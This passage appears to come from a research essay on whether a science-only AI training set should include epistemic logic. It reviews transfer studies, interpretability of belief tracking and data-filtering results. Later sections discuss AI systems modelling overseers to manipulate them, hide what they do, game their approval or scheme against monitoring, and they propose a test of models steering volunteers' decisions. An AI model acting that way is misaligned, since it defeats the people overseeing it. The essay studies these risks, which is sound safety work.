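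It is less clear that the logic caused this result. The checker was a general language model already trained on a vast amount of human writing, and the material for this later training was stories about people moving vegetables between containers, with no formulas. Isolating the effect of the logic would require a second checker with the same amount of training on something else, such as arithmetic solutions.

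The experiment's belief rules also depart from epistemic logic in at least one place. In the worked example in the small models' prompt, Liam tells everyone in the room, including Chloe and Owen, that the celery is in the white bathtub. Under the prompt's rules, a listener believes such a claim if they left the earlier scene before the speaker, as Chloe did. Since everyone heard the claim, Owen should think that Liam thinks that Chloe believes it. But the example's answer is the green bucket, where Chloe last saw the celery, because the rules let public statements change only first-order and second-order beliefs. In epistemic logic, a public announcement affects beliefs of every order, which is why the father's statement made a difference to the muddy children.

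### Puzzles that contain no beliefs

Training on epistemic logic might also help with belief stories by giving practice at following a chain of links, a skill that isn't specific to reasoning about minds. Working out what Ann thinks Bob thinks requires following Ann's links and then Bob's. Many other questions have this form, such as "Who is the nephew of the friend of the person whose hobby is birdwatching?"

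In *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Kabra, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained small models on four sets of computer-generated puzzles, using 10,000 puzzles from one set at a time. One set has questions about invented people with invented hobbies and relatives, another has questions about how two members of an invented family are related, and a third has arithmetic problems. In the fourth, the model has to work out from what characters say which of them are knights, who always tell the truth, and which are knaves, who always lie. Kabra and colleagues then tested the models on questions about the real world that require combining facts from several paragraphs, all supplied in the prompt.

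Training on any of the four sets improved the scores on all five real-world tests. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, raised its scores by 56% to 131% after training on the puzzles about invented people. It can't have learned useful facts from the puzzles, since they contained none. Kabra and colleagues also trained the models with a reward for format alone, to check whether they had merely learned to present their answers properly. Learning the format accounted for much of the gain in one model, which had hardly ever used the right format before, but for little or none in the others.

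Reinforcement learning transferred better than supervised fine-tuning, as in the study by Zhong and colleagues. The table compares the two after training on the arithmetic problems. HotpotQA, one of the real-world tests, is scored from 0 to 1, with partial credit for answers that overlap with the correct one.

| Model and test | Before | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
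| Qwen3-0.6B, new arithmetic problems | 0.02 | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, HotpotQA | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, new arithmetic problems | 0.14 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, HotpotQA | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.67 |

Formal puzzles can improve reasoning about ordinary text, at least in small models. Models seem to learn from them how to combine facts over several steps. If a model got better at belief stories after training on epistemic logic, that skill could be the whole reason, and training on arithmetic might have helped as much. To tell whether epistemic logic itself made a difference, an experiment has to include a group trained on other mathematics.

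The real-world questions were also easier than predicting people in one respect, because the prompt contained every fact needed for the answer. A model trying to predict Ruth would not have a description of her reading habits.

### Children who learn "says that"

There is evidence from children that learning a form of expression can help with understanding beliefs. The sentence "Dad says that Jean is eating fish" can be true even if Jean is not eating fish. Similarly, the formula *B<sub>a</sub>φ*, which means that *a* believes *φ*, can be true when *φ* is false. Some psychologists think that children need sentences of this kind to represent a false belief at all.

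Durrleman, Burnel and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Grammar on Mentalizing*, tested this with 60 French-speaking children who had trouble understanding false beliefs: 24 were developing typically, 16 were autistic and 20 had a language disorder. For several weeks, half of them practised sentences about what people say, see or want, such as "The little girl screams that there is a spider in the bathtub", but none that used "thinks" or "believes". The other half learned vocabulary with similar exercises.

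The sentence group's median score on tasks like the Sally–Anne test rose from 0.5 out of 6 before the training to 4 afterwards. On a second kind of false-belief task, which children could follow from the pictures alone, it rose from 2 to 5 out of 6. The vocabulary group didn't improve significantly on either. Twenty-two children in the sentence group who had made progress took another test four to six weeks later and had kept most of their gains. The three kinds of children responded similarly, though there were too few of each to detect modest differences.

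In *The role of language in the development of false belief understanding* (2003), three-year-olds improved both after hearing such sentences without deception and after conversations about deceptive objects. Seeing the objects without the talk didn't help. *Training Syntax to Enhance Theory of Mind in Children with ASD* describes one such object, a sponge that looks like a rock, and reports that combining the sentences with deceptive situations has worked best. In a study by Hale and Tager-Flusberg, summarised in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of social cognition training success*, children trained on the sentences also improved at understanding false beliefs, but children trained on false beliefs didn't improve at the sentences. Other researchers have found no benefit from the sentences alone.

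A notation for beliefs may therefore help a learner reason about them. But these children had spent years among people who were sometimes mistaken, so the sentences may have helped them express something they had half noticed. A language model trained on ordinary text is in a similar position, since that text contains many examples of people being mistaken. A model trained only on science would have far fewer examples to which it could apply the notation.

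### What the models compute internally

Looking inside a language model can show whether it has a special mechanism for beliefs or uses one that also serves other purposes. The model processes text in a series of layers, each containing attention heads, small components that copy information from earlier words to the current one.

Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, examined the heads of Qwen2.5-14B, a model with 1,920 of them. In one of their stories, Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and drives on, and Bob then moves the truck to Juniper Lane. In another version she watches him move it. The model has to say where Alice would go to find the truck. Sahin and colleagues wanted to know which heads register that her belief is out of date:

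1. They took two stories, one in which Alice misses the move and one in which she sees it, and swapped the street names in one of them so that both had the same correct answer.
2. They ran the model on the first story and saved the output of a single head at the last word of the prompt.
3. They ran it on the second story with the saved output in place of that head's own.
4. They measured how far this shifted the model towards the other street.

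A head that carries only the name of the right street has no effect here, because the name is the same in both stories. The model is pushed towards the wrong street by heads that carry the information that her belief is out of date. Repeating this for every head and averaging over many pairs of stories gives 1,920 numbers, each measuring one head's influence.

Sahin and colleagues made two more such lists. One came from stories about a photograph taken before or after the truck moved, like Zaitchik's control for the Sally–Anne task. The other came from short Python programs in which a copied list can go out of date, as Sally's belief does. After *b = a.copy()*, a later change to the list *a* leaves *b* as it was, whereas after *b = a* both names refer to the same list, so *b* changes too.

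The lists for beliefs and code had a correlation of 0.90, compared with 0.85 for photographs and code and 0.76 for beliefs and photographs. A correlation of 1 would mean that the heads' influence followed exactly the same pattern. A different set of heads, mostly in later layers, retrieved the answer itself.

To test whether the heads also carry the same signal, the researchers measured how the outputs of 22 heads differed on average between out-of-date and up-to-date photographs, then added that difference to the same heads' outputs while the model read a story about Alice. This moved the model's answer about as strongly as the corresponding difference from belief stories did, and the difference from code had about three-quarters of that effect. The signal carried over less well from belief stories to the Python programs, where the difference from belief stories had only 36% of the effect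 of the difference from code. The mechanism is therefore shared but not identical.

The experiment can't show that a model could learn to track false beliefs from code alone, because the model had already been trained on both stories and code. The shared heads may have developed from stories and then proved useful for code, or the reverse, or they may have developed from both at once. Finding out would require training one model without stories and another without code. Sahin and colleagues did not investigate how the heads arise.

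The model also has to infer from the story that Alice can't see the truck once she has driven away, whereas in Python the word *copy* makes it explicit that *b* will keep its old value. Bolander had to supply this same kind of inference, about who sees what, by hand for the Sally–Anne task. The stories were also simple, with three basic plots and only first-order beliefs. The method revealed only a shared mechanism, so one specific to beliefs might still exist.

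Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, worked out in more detail how models look up what a character believes. They studied three models, the largest with 405 billion parameters. In a typical story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, Carla fills a cup with coffee, and the question is what Carla believes the cup contains. The model finds the answer in four steps:

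1. While reading, it labels each person, container and drink as the first or second of its kind.
2. Alongside each drink, it stores the labels of the person and the container that go with it.
3. When it reaches the question, it produces the labels for Carla and the cup and finds the drink stored with matching labels. This tells it that it needs the second drink.
4. It goes back to the second drink and retrieves the word "coffee".

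Prakash and colleagues call steps 3 and 4 lookbacks. The evidence for them again comes from replacing one run's internal values with another's. The researchers took values from a second story, in which the answer was "tea" and tea was the first drink, and put them into the run on the first story. When they replaced values in the late layers, the model answered "tea". When they replaced values in the middle layers, it answered "beer", which is wrong for both stories. The middle layers must therefore have carried something like "the first drink" rather than a particular word.

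When a story says that Bob can observe Carla, the model creates another label that connects the two. It uses this label to look up what Carla did and adds the result to Bob's beliefs. This resembles the condition "Sally sees Anne" in Bolander's event models, although nobody taught these models epistemic logic. The stories state who can see whom, and the researchers analysed only stories that the models had answered correctly, so the mechanism explains how the models succeed on easy cases.

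Sahin and colleagues suggest that the two findings fit together because the signal that something is out of date would determine whether a lookback retrieves the old value or the current one. Both mechanisms keep track of information, which stories, programs and long calculations all require. Training on mathematics and code may therefore strengthen some of the mechanisms a model uses for false beliefs, even if the training data contains no mention of knowledge. Neither study looked at how people act on their beliefs, which is a separate question.

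### An experiment on epistemic logic and real people

A search of preprints posted since June 2025 found no study that trained a language model on epistemic logic alone, and therefore none that tested how well such a model predicts real people, though a single search can miss studies. Sileo and Lernould trained a small model on their epistemic puzzles in 2023, but they did so to find wordings that gave away the answers.

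A suitable experiment would need two starting models. One is an ordinary language model, and the other has trained from scratch on mathematics and science only. The second is expensive but necessary, because an ordinary model already knows a lot about people, and training in logic might simply make it better at using that knowledge. Copies of each starting model would then go through one of five kinds of further training:

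| Group | What it trains on | What the group is for |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic logic | Problems about what agents know, with Kripke models, announcements and private events | The training in question |
| Relabelled | The same problems with all mention of knowledge removed | Separates the mathematics from its application to knowers |
| Other mathematics | Algebra problems of similar difficulty | Measures the effect of general practice in reasoning |
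| Format only | Rewards for presenting answers correctly | Measures gains that come from tidier answers |
| Belief stories | Ordinary stories checked for shortcuts | Shows whether the tests can detect an improvement |

The truth condition for knowledge makes the relabelled group possible. One can replace "Ann knows *φ*" with "*φ* is true at every point that a red arrow leads to" without changing the underlying problems or their answers. The epistemic problems should call the agents *a* and *b* and tell no stories, since stories about Ann and Bob would teach the model about more than logic.

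All groups should get the same amount of reinforcement learning. Each group should also have several training runs, because chance differences between runs could otherwise look like an effect. The tests would cover the four distances. For new puzzles and new logic, a program can compute the answers. The belief stories should come from datasets without known shortcuts and include questions about what the characters will do.

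For the test on people, 200 volunteers could play Ruth's part and decide whether to approve ten code changes each. The researchers control which messages each volunteer receives, so they know what each one has seen. In some cases, the volunteer has seen everything relevant. In others, a test fails after the volunteer has read the report. In a third kind, the volunteer has all the facts but needs two steps of reasoning to notice the problem, and the dirty faces experiments suggest that many will miss it. The model reads the record of who received what and gives a probability that the volunteer approves. Its score should depend on how much closer these probabilities are to the actual decisions than the overall approval rate would be if given every time.

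In the cases that need two steps, training might make a model worse at predicting people. A model that has learned epistemic logic too literally would predict that every volunteer draws every conclusion.

Researchers would need a separate test of how well the models can influence people. A model could choose two true facts to show a volunteer, aiming for a particular decision. The researchers would compare how often each group's models succeed, and tell the volunteers afterwards what had happened.

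With 2,000 decisions and predictions that are right about 70% of the time, the difference between two groups has a margin of error of about 2.8 percentage points. The formula is 1.96 × √(2 × 0.7 × 0.3 / 2,000). Decisions by the same volunteer resemble each other, which widens the margin, while testing all models on the same decisions narrows it. The researchers could therefore announce in advance that they will treat a difference of less than three points as negligible. The results would count as follows:

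| Result with real people | What it supports |
|---|---|
| The epistemic group beats the relabelled group, even when the starting model knew only science | The worry is right: learning about knowledge teaches a model something about people |
| The same, but only when the starting model was an ordinary one | Epistemic logic helps a model use what it has already learned from human writing |
| The epistemic and relabelled groups improve equally | The mathematics transfers, and leaving out the word "knows" makes no difference |
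| Only the group trained on belief stories improves | The worry is wrong for models of this size |
| No group improves | The test is too insensitive to support either side |

Most of the training studies used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, far smaller than the best current ones. A negative result from a small model would therefore leave open what a larger one might learn.

On belief stories, the epistemic and relabelled groups will most likely both improve a little, by similar amounts. Kabra and colleagues got their gains from puzzles without any beliefs in them, and the mechanisms that Sahin and Prakash found don't depend on the word "knows" either. There is much less evidence on which to base a prediction for real people. The volunteers' decisions will depend partly on how carefully they read and how much they mind delaying a colleague, and none of the puzzles in the five groups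 contain information about either.

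## Deciding whether a science-only training set should include epistemic logic

A developer assembling a science-only training set may have to choose the data before anyone has run such an experiment. Whether to include epistemic logic depends on why the developer is leaving out material about people.

### The argument for leaving people out

*Thoughts on Human Models* (Kumar and Garrabrant, 2019) makes the main argument, calling for more research on safe AI systems that don't model people. Its example is a system that designs a city's transit network. Engineers test the system on invented cities and inspect the results before using it on the real one. If the system models transport but not people, a design that looks good to the engineers probably is good. If it has also learned what engineers approve of, it may have fitted the design to their approval, so their inspection is a weaker check.

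Bugs are another reason. A good psychological model of the overseers would help a system hide what it is doing, and Kumar and Garrabrant think a small design error could turn a system that models people accurately into one that manipulates them. Errors can also do more harm when a system's goal refers to people. In 2019, OpenAI was fine-tuning a language model on human ratings when a bug reversed the sign of the reward. Raters had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model learned to write nothing else while the staff slept. In a system that solves abstract puzzles, the same bug would probably only make it bad at solving them.

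In 2020 the researcher Evan Hubinger described a version of the idea called STEM AI. A developer would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and inspect its internals to check that it wasn't reasoning about anything else. Such a model might help cure major diseases. But Hubinger pointed out that it couldn't help with research on making AI systems do what people want, since that research is about people. It might therefore speed up the development of powerful AI without making it safer.

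### Shah's objections

Garrabrant debated the idea in 2021 with Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind. By then his main reason for it was the difficulty of oversight. He thought that after twenty years of work, people might be able to look inside a system and tell whether it is thinking about physics or about people. He had no hope of telling whether a system that thinks about people does so honestly or to manipulate them. He thought a ban on the whole subject would at least be possible to enforce.

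Shah agreed that systems which model people are harder to oversee, but he thought the ban would sacrifice too much, because avoiding human models would mean giving up oversight of the system's reasoning, which he considers one of the more promising ways to make AI safe. Overseers who only mark a system's answers reveal little about themselves, but if they also comment on how it reached the answers, the system learns how they think. Shah guessed that such comments would multiply the information about people tenfold for a physics task (he said he had made the number up), but would add only about 1% for sales or marketing, because those tasks already involve so much information about people.

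Garrabrant agreed with the point about comments but replied that the two approaches carry different risks. A system that gets no comments on its reasoning may come to reason in ways nobody understands, while one that gets them may learn to fool the people who write them. He wasn't sure which was worse. He wanted more research on the first approach because neither satisfied him and few people were working on that one.

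Shah also doubted that the protection would last. A system far more intelligent than people, if it had goals of its own, would have a reason to learn about the people around it and could do so quickly. He expected a science-only system to be safer up to somewhat above human ability, but more frightening far beyond that. Garrabrant agreed that nobody should rely on the approach forever.

An audience member asked about decision theory, which concerns agents in general, not humans specifically. Garrabrant said that thinking about agents in general worried him too, though less than thinking about people. He didn't know whether a very capable system could do without such thinking. Shah said that anyone who wants to exclude the reasoning a system would need to plan a betrayal should probably exclude general reasoning about agents. Epistemic logic is general reasoning about agents, so a strict version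 of the proposal would exclude it.

### Taking away the goals instead

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, and his colleagues proposed a different route to safety in 2025. Their Scientist AI would explain what it observes and answer questions with probabilities, but it would have no goals and take no actions. The design allows it to know about people. One intended use is to estimate whether another AI system's proposed action would cause harm. If the action is sending Ruth a report, the estimate depends on what she would believe after reading it, so a developer who followed this plan would want epistemic logic in the training data.

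The two plans protect against different things. A system without goals wouldn't try to get Ruth's approval, but it might well be able to answer the question "Which wording would make Ruth approve this?", and whoever asked could use the answer. A science-only system is supposed to be unable to answer such questions. Epistemic logic is a problem only for a developer who wants the system to have that limit.

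### Where else the same structure occurs

Epistemic logic would teach a science-only system the structure of nested belief and rules for updating it. It contains no facts about how far a particular person reasons, what she has read or what she cares about, and influencing someone depends mostly on such facts. Removing the logic would help only if the structure were hard to learn elsewhere, but several technical fields have their own versions of it.

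**Distributed computing.** Suppose servers A, B and C each hold a copy of a database and number the changes they make. Server A can keep a table, called a matrix clock, with a row and a column for each server. If the entry in row B, column C is 12, A knows that B has received C's first 12 changes. Row A records what A itself has received, which is first-order knowledge, and the other rows record second-order knowledge. A third dimension would record third-order knowledge. The servers attach their tables to the messages they exchange, and each server updates its own table from the ones it receives. Once every entry in column C is at least 12, A knows that every server has those 12 changes, so A can delete them from its log.

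In 1978, Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder published a cryptographic method for two parties on a network to confirm each other's identity. In 1995, Gavin Lowe found that if Ann starts a conversation with a dishonest party, that party can reuse her messages to start another conversation with Bob. Bob then wrongly believes that he is talking to Ann, who correctly believes that she is talking to the dishonest party. Lowe fixed this flaw by adding one name to one message. Anyone who studies the attack learns how to give somebody a false belief by forwarding true messages, which is closer to manipulation than anything in the muddy children puzzle.

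Harsanyi's types, from game theory, encode nested beliefs. A developer could remove game theory too, but biologists use it to study animal conflict and engineers use it to design networks and auctions.

Sahin and colleagues found that one language model uses many of the same components to handle outdated beliefs and outdated Python lists. In one logic of programs, *[a][b]φ* means that *φ* is true after every run of program *a* followed by a run of program *b*. This formula has the same truth condition as *K<sub>a</sub>K<sub>b</sub>φ*, except that runs of a program replace links between worlds.

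Even laboratory science often has to describe what people don't know. In a double-blind drug trial, neither the patients nor their doctors know who is getting the drug, and researchers sometimes ask the patients to guess, to check whether they could tell. A filter that removed every passage about what somebody knows or believes would also remove a good deal of medicine. Kumar and Garrabrant concede that complete separation is difficult, since even abstract puzzles contain information about the people who designed them.

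### What filtering can remove

Developers who don't want a model to know about a subject can filter it out of the training data and train the model from scratch. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this with biology that could help someone build a weapon. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens, with and without the material. The filtered models did no better than chance on a test of this material in which the model rates each possible answer separately, and they matched the unfiltered model on other subjects. They also resisted fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. But they did well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer.

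Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to remove medicine while keeping biology by cutting individual words and phrases from the training data rather than whole documents. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, was about as good at medical text as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. Discarding whole documents was less effective, matching an unfiltered model trained with 1/30 of the computation. The effect grew with model size, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to filter the training data of a much larger model.

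These results are about knowledge that is concentrated in recognisable passages. O'Brien and colleagues compared their success with studies in which filtering out toxic text didn't reliably make models safer. They suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but fails for general tendencies that a model can pick up anywhere. Rathi and Radford mention a related weakness in their filter, which looks for passages that contain medical knowledge. Some passages may make a model better at medicine without containing any such knowledge, and the filter would miss those.

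A model can still learn about a subject removed from its training data if that subject has a lot in common with what is left. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models on protein sequences with the viral ones taken out, then tested how well the models predicted the effects of mutations. Going from the smallest model to the largest still improved predictions for viral proteins by 36% as much as it did without the filter, so the models had learned something about viruses from proteins that weren't viral. The filter made predictions much worse for retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, but hardly changed them for the influenza family.

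If epistemic logic behaves in the same way, a filter would remove some of it very well. The names of the axioms, the product update and the muddy children occur in a small literature that a classifier could easily learn to recognise. The practice of keeping track of who has which information would remain, because it occurs in the material about servers, protocols and programs. A single prompt could also teach the filtered model the logic itself. A model needs some background in biology to use a passage about virology, but the truth condition for knowledge fits in one sentence, and a model that is good at mathematics could apply it at once.

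### What removal would cost

Filtering takes little computation, less than 1% of the amount used for training in the case of O'Brien and colleagues' classifier. The losses come from what the filter removes by mistake and from the work the model can no longer do.

Keyword filters would discard an especially large amount of unrelated text here, because epistemic logic uses everyday words. "Knowledge", "belief", "agent" and "world" also occur in texts on databases, robotics and statistics, where "belief propagation" is a standard algorithm unrelated to minds. Even with the more distinctive vocabulary of dangerous biology, a keyword list removed 9.36% of the documents in the last stage of training. The share fell to 4.96% after a classifier checked the flagged documents and restored the harmless ones. Classifiers make mistakes too, and Rathi and Radford found that their models lost a little knowledge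 of biology along with knowledge of medicine.

Some of the lost work would matter for safety. Engineers use logics of knowledge to prove that a protocol doesn't leak a secret. Overseers could also use the logic to check an AI system's reports, for example by asking whether a report that lists only the tests that passed would leave Ruth with a false belief about the one that failed. A model that had never seen the formalism would be a poor assistant for this work, at least until someone put the definitions in its prompt.

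### Which test to run after filtering

A low score on questions about Kripke models would show only that the filter had removed the vocabulary. The developer should train three small science-only models: one with epistemic logic, one with other mathematics in its place, and one that also lacks distributed computing, cryptography and game theory. All three should then take these tests:

1. **Closed book.** Questions about epistemic logic without any help. If the filtered models do well, the filter has leaked.
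2. **Open book.** The same questions with a page of definitions in the prompt. If the filtered models catch up, removal has achieved little.
3. **Other subjects.** Questions in which machines have to keep track of one another's information, with no mention of knowledge or belief.
4. **People.** Predictions of what volunteers in Ruth's position will approve, given a plain log of which messages each of them received. A science-only model may not understand office chat, and the log keeps that from deciding the result.
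5. **Learning speed.** The people test again, after fine-tuning on 100, 1,000 and 10,000 past decisions by other volunteers.

The questions need checking for shortcuts first. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the standard test of dangerous biology, which has four options per question.

The test of learning speed matters most. Researchers who study filtering usually worry that an outsider will deliberately restore the missing knowledge. Maiwald and colleagues restored their largest model's performance on viral proteins for at most about $80 of computing time. With a science-only system, the overseers themselves might restore the missing knowledge by commenting on its work. An overseer who writes 1,000 words of comments on each of 250 working days produces roughly 330,000 tokens a year, about a thousandth of what the filtered biology models resisted.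 But a system that already has the structure of nested belief might need far fewer examples to learn how one particular person thinks. If the model with epistemic logic learns about the volunteers noticeably faster than the model without it, the developer should leave the logic out.

### The case for removal and the case for keeping it

The best argument for removal is that leaving epistemic logic out is easier to reverse than including it. A developer can add it later by fine-tuning but will struggle to remove it once a model has learned it, because methods for making a trained model forget usually fail after a little further training. The literature is small, so most scientific work would lose little without it. Overseers are also bound to reveal something about themselves, and a system that already has a theory of belief might infer more from what they reveal. Kumar and Garrabrant add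 that if modelling people is a bad idea, it is best not to do it at all.

The case for keeping epistemic logic is that removing it would be a half measure. The training set would still contain the matrix clocks and the forged conversations, and a developer who believed the system couldn't reason about beliefs might check it less carefully. Removing those subjects as well would make the system useless for much of computer science. The ability that overseers have most reason to fear also depends on facts about people, and a filter is best at removing those facts.

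The two sides would disagree less if they knew whether a science-only model reasons any worse about nested information without the logic than with it, which the second and third tests would settle. They would also disagree less if they knew whether the logic helps a model learn about a particular person faster, which the test of learning speed would settle. They also need to know how much the overseers will reveal in practice, which depends on how the developer organises oversight.

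Until someone runs the tests, the developer doesn't have to treat everything with "knowledge" in its title alike. The literature falls into parts that differ a lot in what they contain about people:

| Material | What it contains about people | Sensible default |
|---|---|---|
| Axioms, Kripke models, updates, proofs about networks | Almost nothing | Keep |
| The muddy children and similar puzzles | Simple stories about perfect reasoners | Keep, with the people renamed *a* and *b* |
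| Experiments with the dirty faces game, level-k estimates | How often real people miss a conclusion | Remove |
| Studies of persuasion and negotiation | Which facts and words change a decision | Remove |
| Descriptions of the overseers, their tests and their monitoring | What these particular people check | Remove first |

Sorting by discipline wouldn't separate the experiments from the theorems, because economics journals publish both. The last row has the most direct bearing on oversight. Rathi and Radford suggest filtering out material about how researchers test and monitor AI systems, to make it harder for a model to scheme against those researchers. They didn't try it, but such documents are specific and fairly easy to recognise, like the biology that O'Brien's filter removed. A system that knew every theorem about common knowledge would still have to find out how particular people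 behave, for example that Ruth reads only the first page of a report.
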